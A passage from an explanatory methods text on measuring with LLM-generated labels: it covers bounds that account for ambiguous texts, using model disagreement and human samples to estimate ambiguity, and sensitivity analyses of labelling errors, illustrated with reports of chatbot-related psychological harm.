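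(1/N) × Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ and (1/N) × Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

where Aᵢ is 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear.

Suppose a model labels 230 of 1,000 reports as describing psychological harm. Eighty of the 1,000 reports are ambiguous, and the model labelled 50 of those "yes". The lower bound leaves out these 50, which gives 180 reports, or 18%. The upper bound adds all 80 ambiguous reports to the 180, which gives 260, or 26%. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of ambiguous texts.

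To find the ambiguous reports without anyone reading all 1,000, the researcher has several models label them and provisionally treats those with strong disagreement as ambiguous. People then judge a random sample, and the researcher uses their judgments to correct the provisional count in the same way as DSL corrects labels.

For example, suppose the models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 reports, and these are marked as ambiguous. People then examine a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 and find 8 reports wrongly marked as ambiguous and 4 ambiguous reports on which the models agreed. Each report in the sample represents five, so the estimated number of ambiguous reports is 100 + 5 × (4 − 8) = 80.

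Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label can't be ruled out. Overlooking ambiguous texts makes the bounds too narrow, while marking too many only widens them.

Wide bounds can leave a comparison undecided. If the share is between 18% and 26% in one group and between 12% and 20% in another, the difference could be anywhere from −2 to 14 percentage points, before any allowance for sampling error. This range fairly describes what the codebook can establish.

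The basic bounds also require the labels on clear texts to be right. They account for reasonable disagreement about what a text means, but not for a clear case of harm that every model and person overlooks.

### How large the errors would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much possible errors would change the result. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) did this for studies that use a model's yes-or-no label to explain an outcome. They varied the share of wrong labels, how common the code was, and whether the errors were related to other variables.

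If the errors are random, the estimated effect shrinks by a predictable amount. When 20% of labels are wrong and the code applies to half the items, the estimate is 60% of the true effect. When the code applies to a quarter of the items, it falls to 49%, because false positives make up a larger share of the items marked "yes". A correction based on the rates of false positives and false negatives removed most of this bias in the simulations.

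The correction was less reliable when errors depended on the label or the outcome. In a dataset of social media posts, three GPT models missed 34–42% of the offensive posts but wrongly flagged only about 15% of the inoffensive ones. Bisbee and Spirling warn that their correction might fail or exaggerate the effect in such cases.

Even so, they conclude that wrong labels will rarely overturn a study's findings. This seems to conflict with the results of Baumann and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. A strong effect can shrink by 40% and remain significant, while many of the hypotheses in the larger study had weak effects or none. Both sets of results suggest that a large effect will usually survive ordinary labelling errors, but a small or borderline one may not.

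Bisbee and Spirling say that either people or a leading model can code the sample used to measure the errors. Using a leading model is riskier, because any mistakes it shares with the first model would make the measured error rate too low.

The same two researchers wrote a 2026 working paper, *What to Do When Humans Are No Longer the Gold Standard*. Nakamura and colleagues cite it as a sensitivity analysis for errors that are not random, but argue that their own bounds can be more informative because those bounds use evidence about which texts are ambiguous.

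A simple sensitivity analysis can show how much of the 10-point difference between the two groups of chatbot reports could come from the model's errors. Those errors could explain the whole difference only if the model's net error (the share wrongly marked "yes" minus the share wrongly marked "no") differed by 10 points between the groups. If people checked 200 reports from each group and found that the net error differed by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, the model's errors could explain at most about 5 points, and roughly half of the difference would remain.

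That check covers only mistakes that the people noticed. The team still has to judge whether mistakes that people share with the model could plausibly explain the remaining 5 points. Both would have to record harm that isn't there, or miss harm that is, in 5 more reports per 100 in one group than in the other. An expert can help the team judge how likely that is by reading some of the reports on which people and the model agree.
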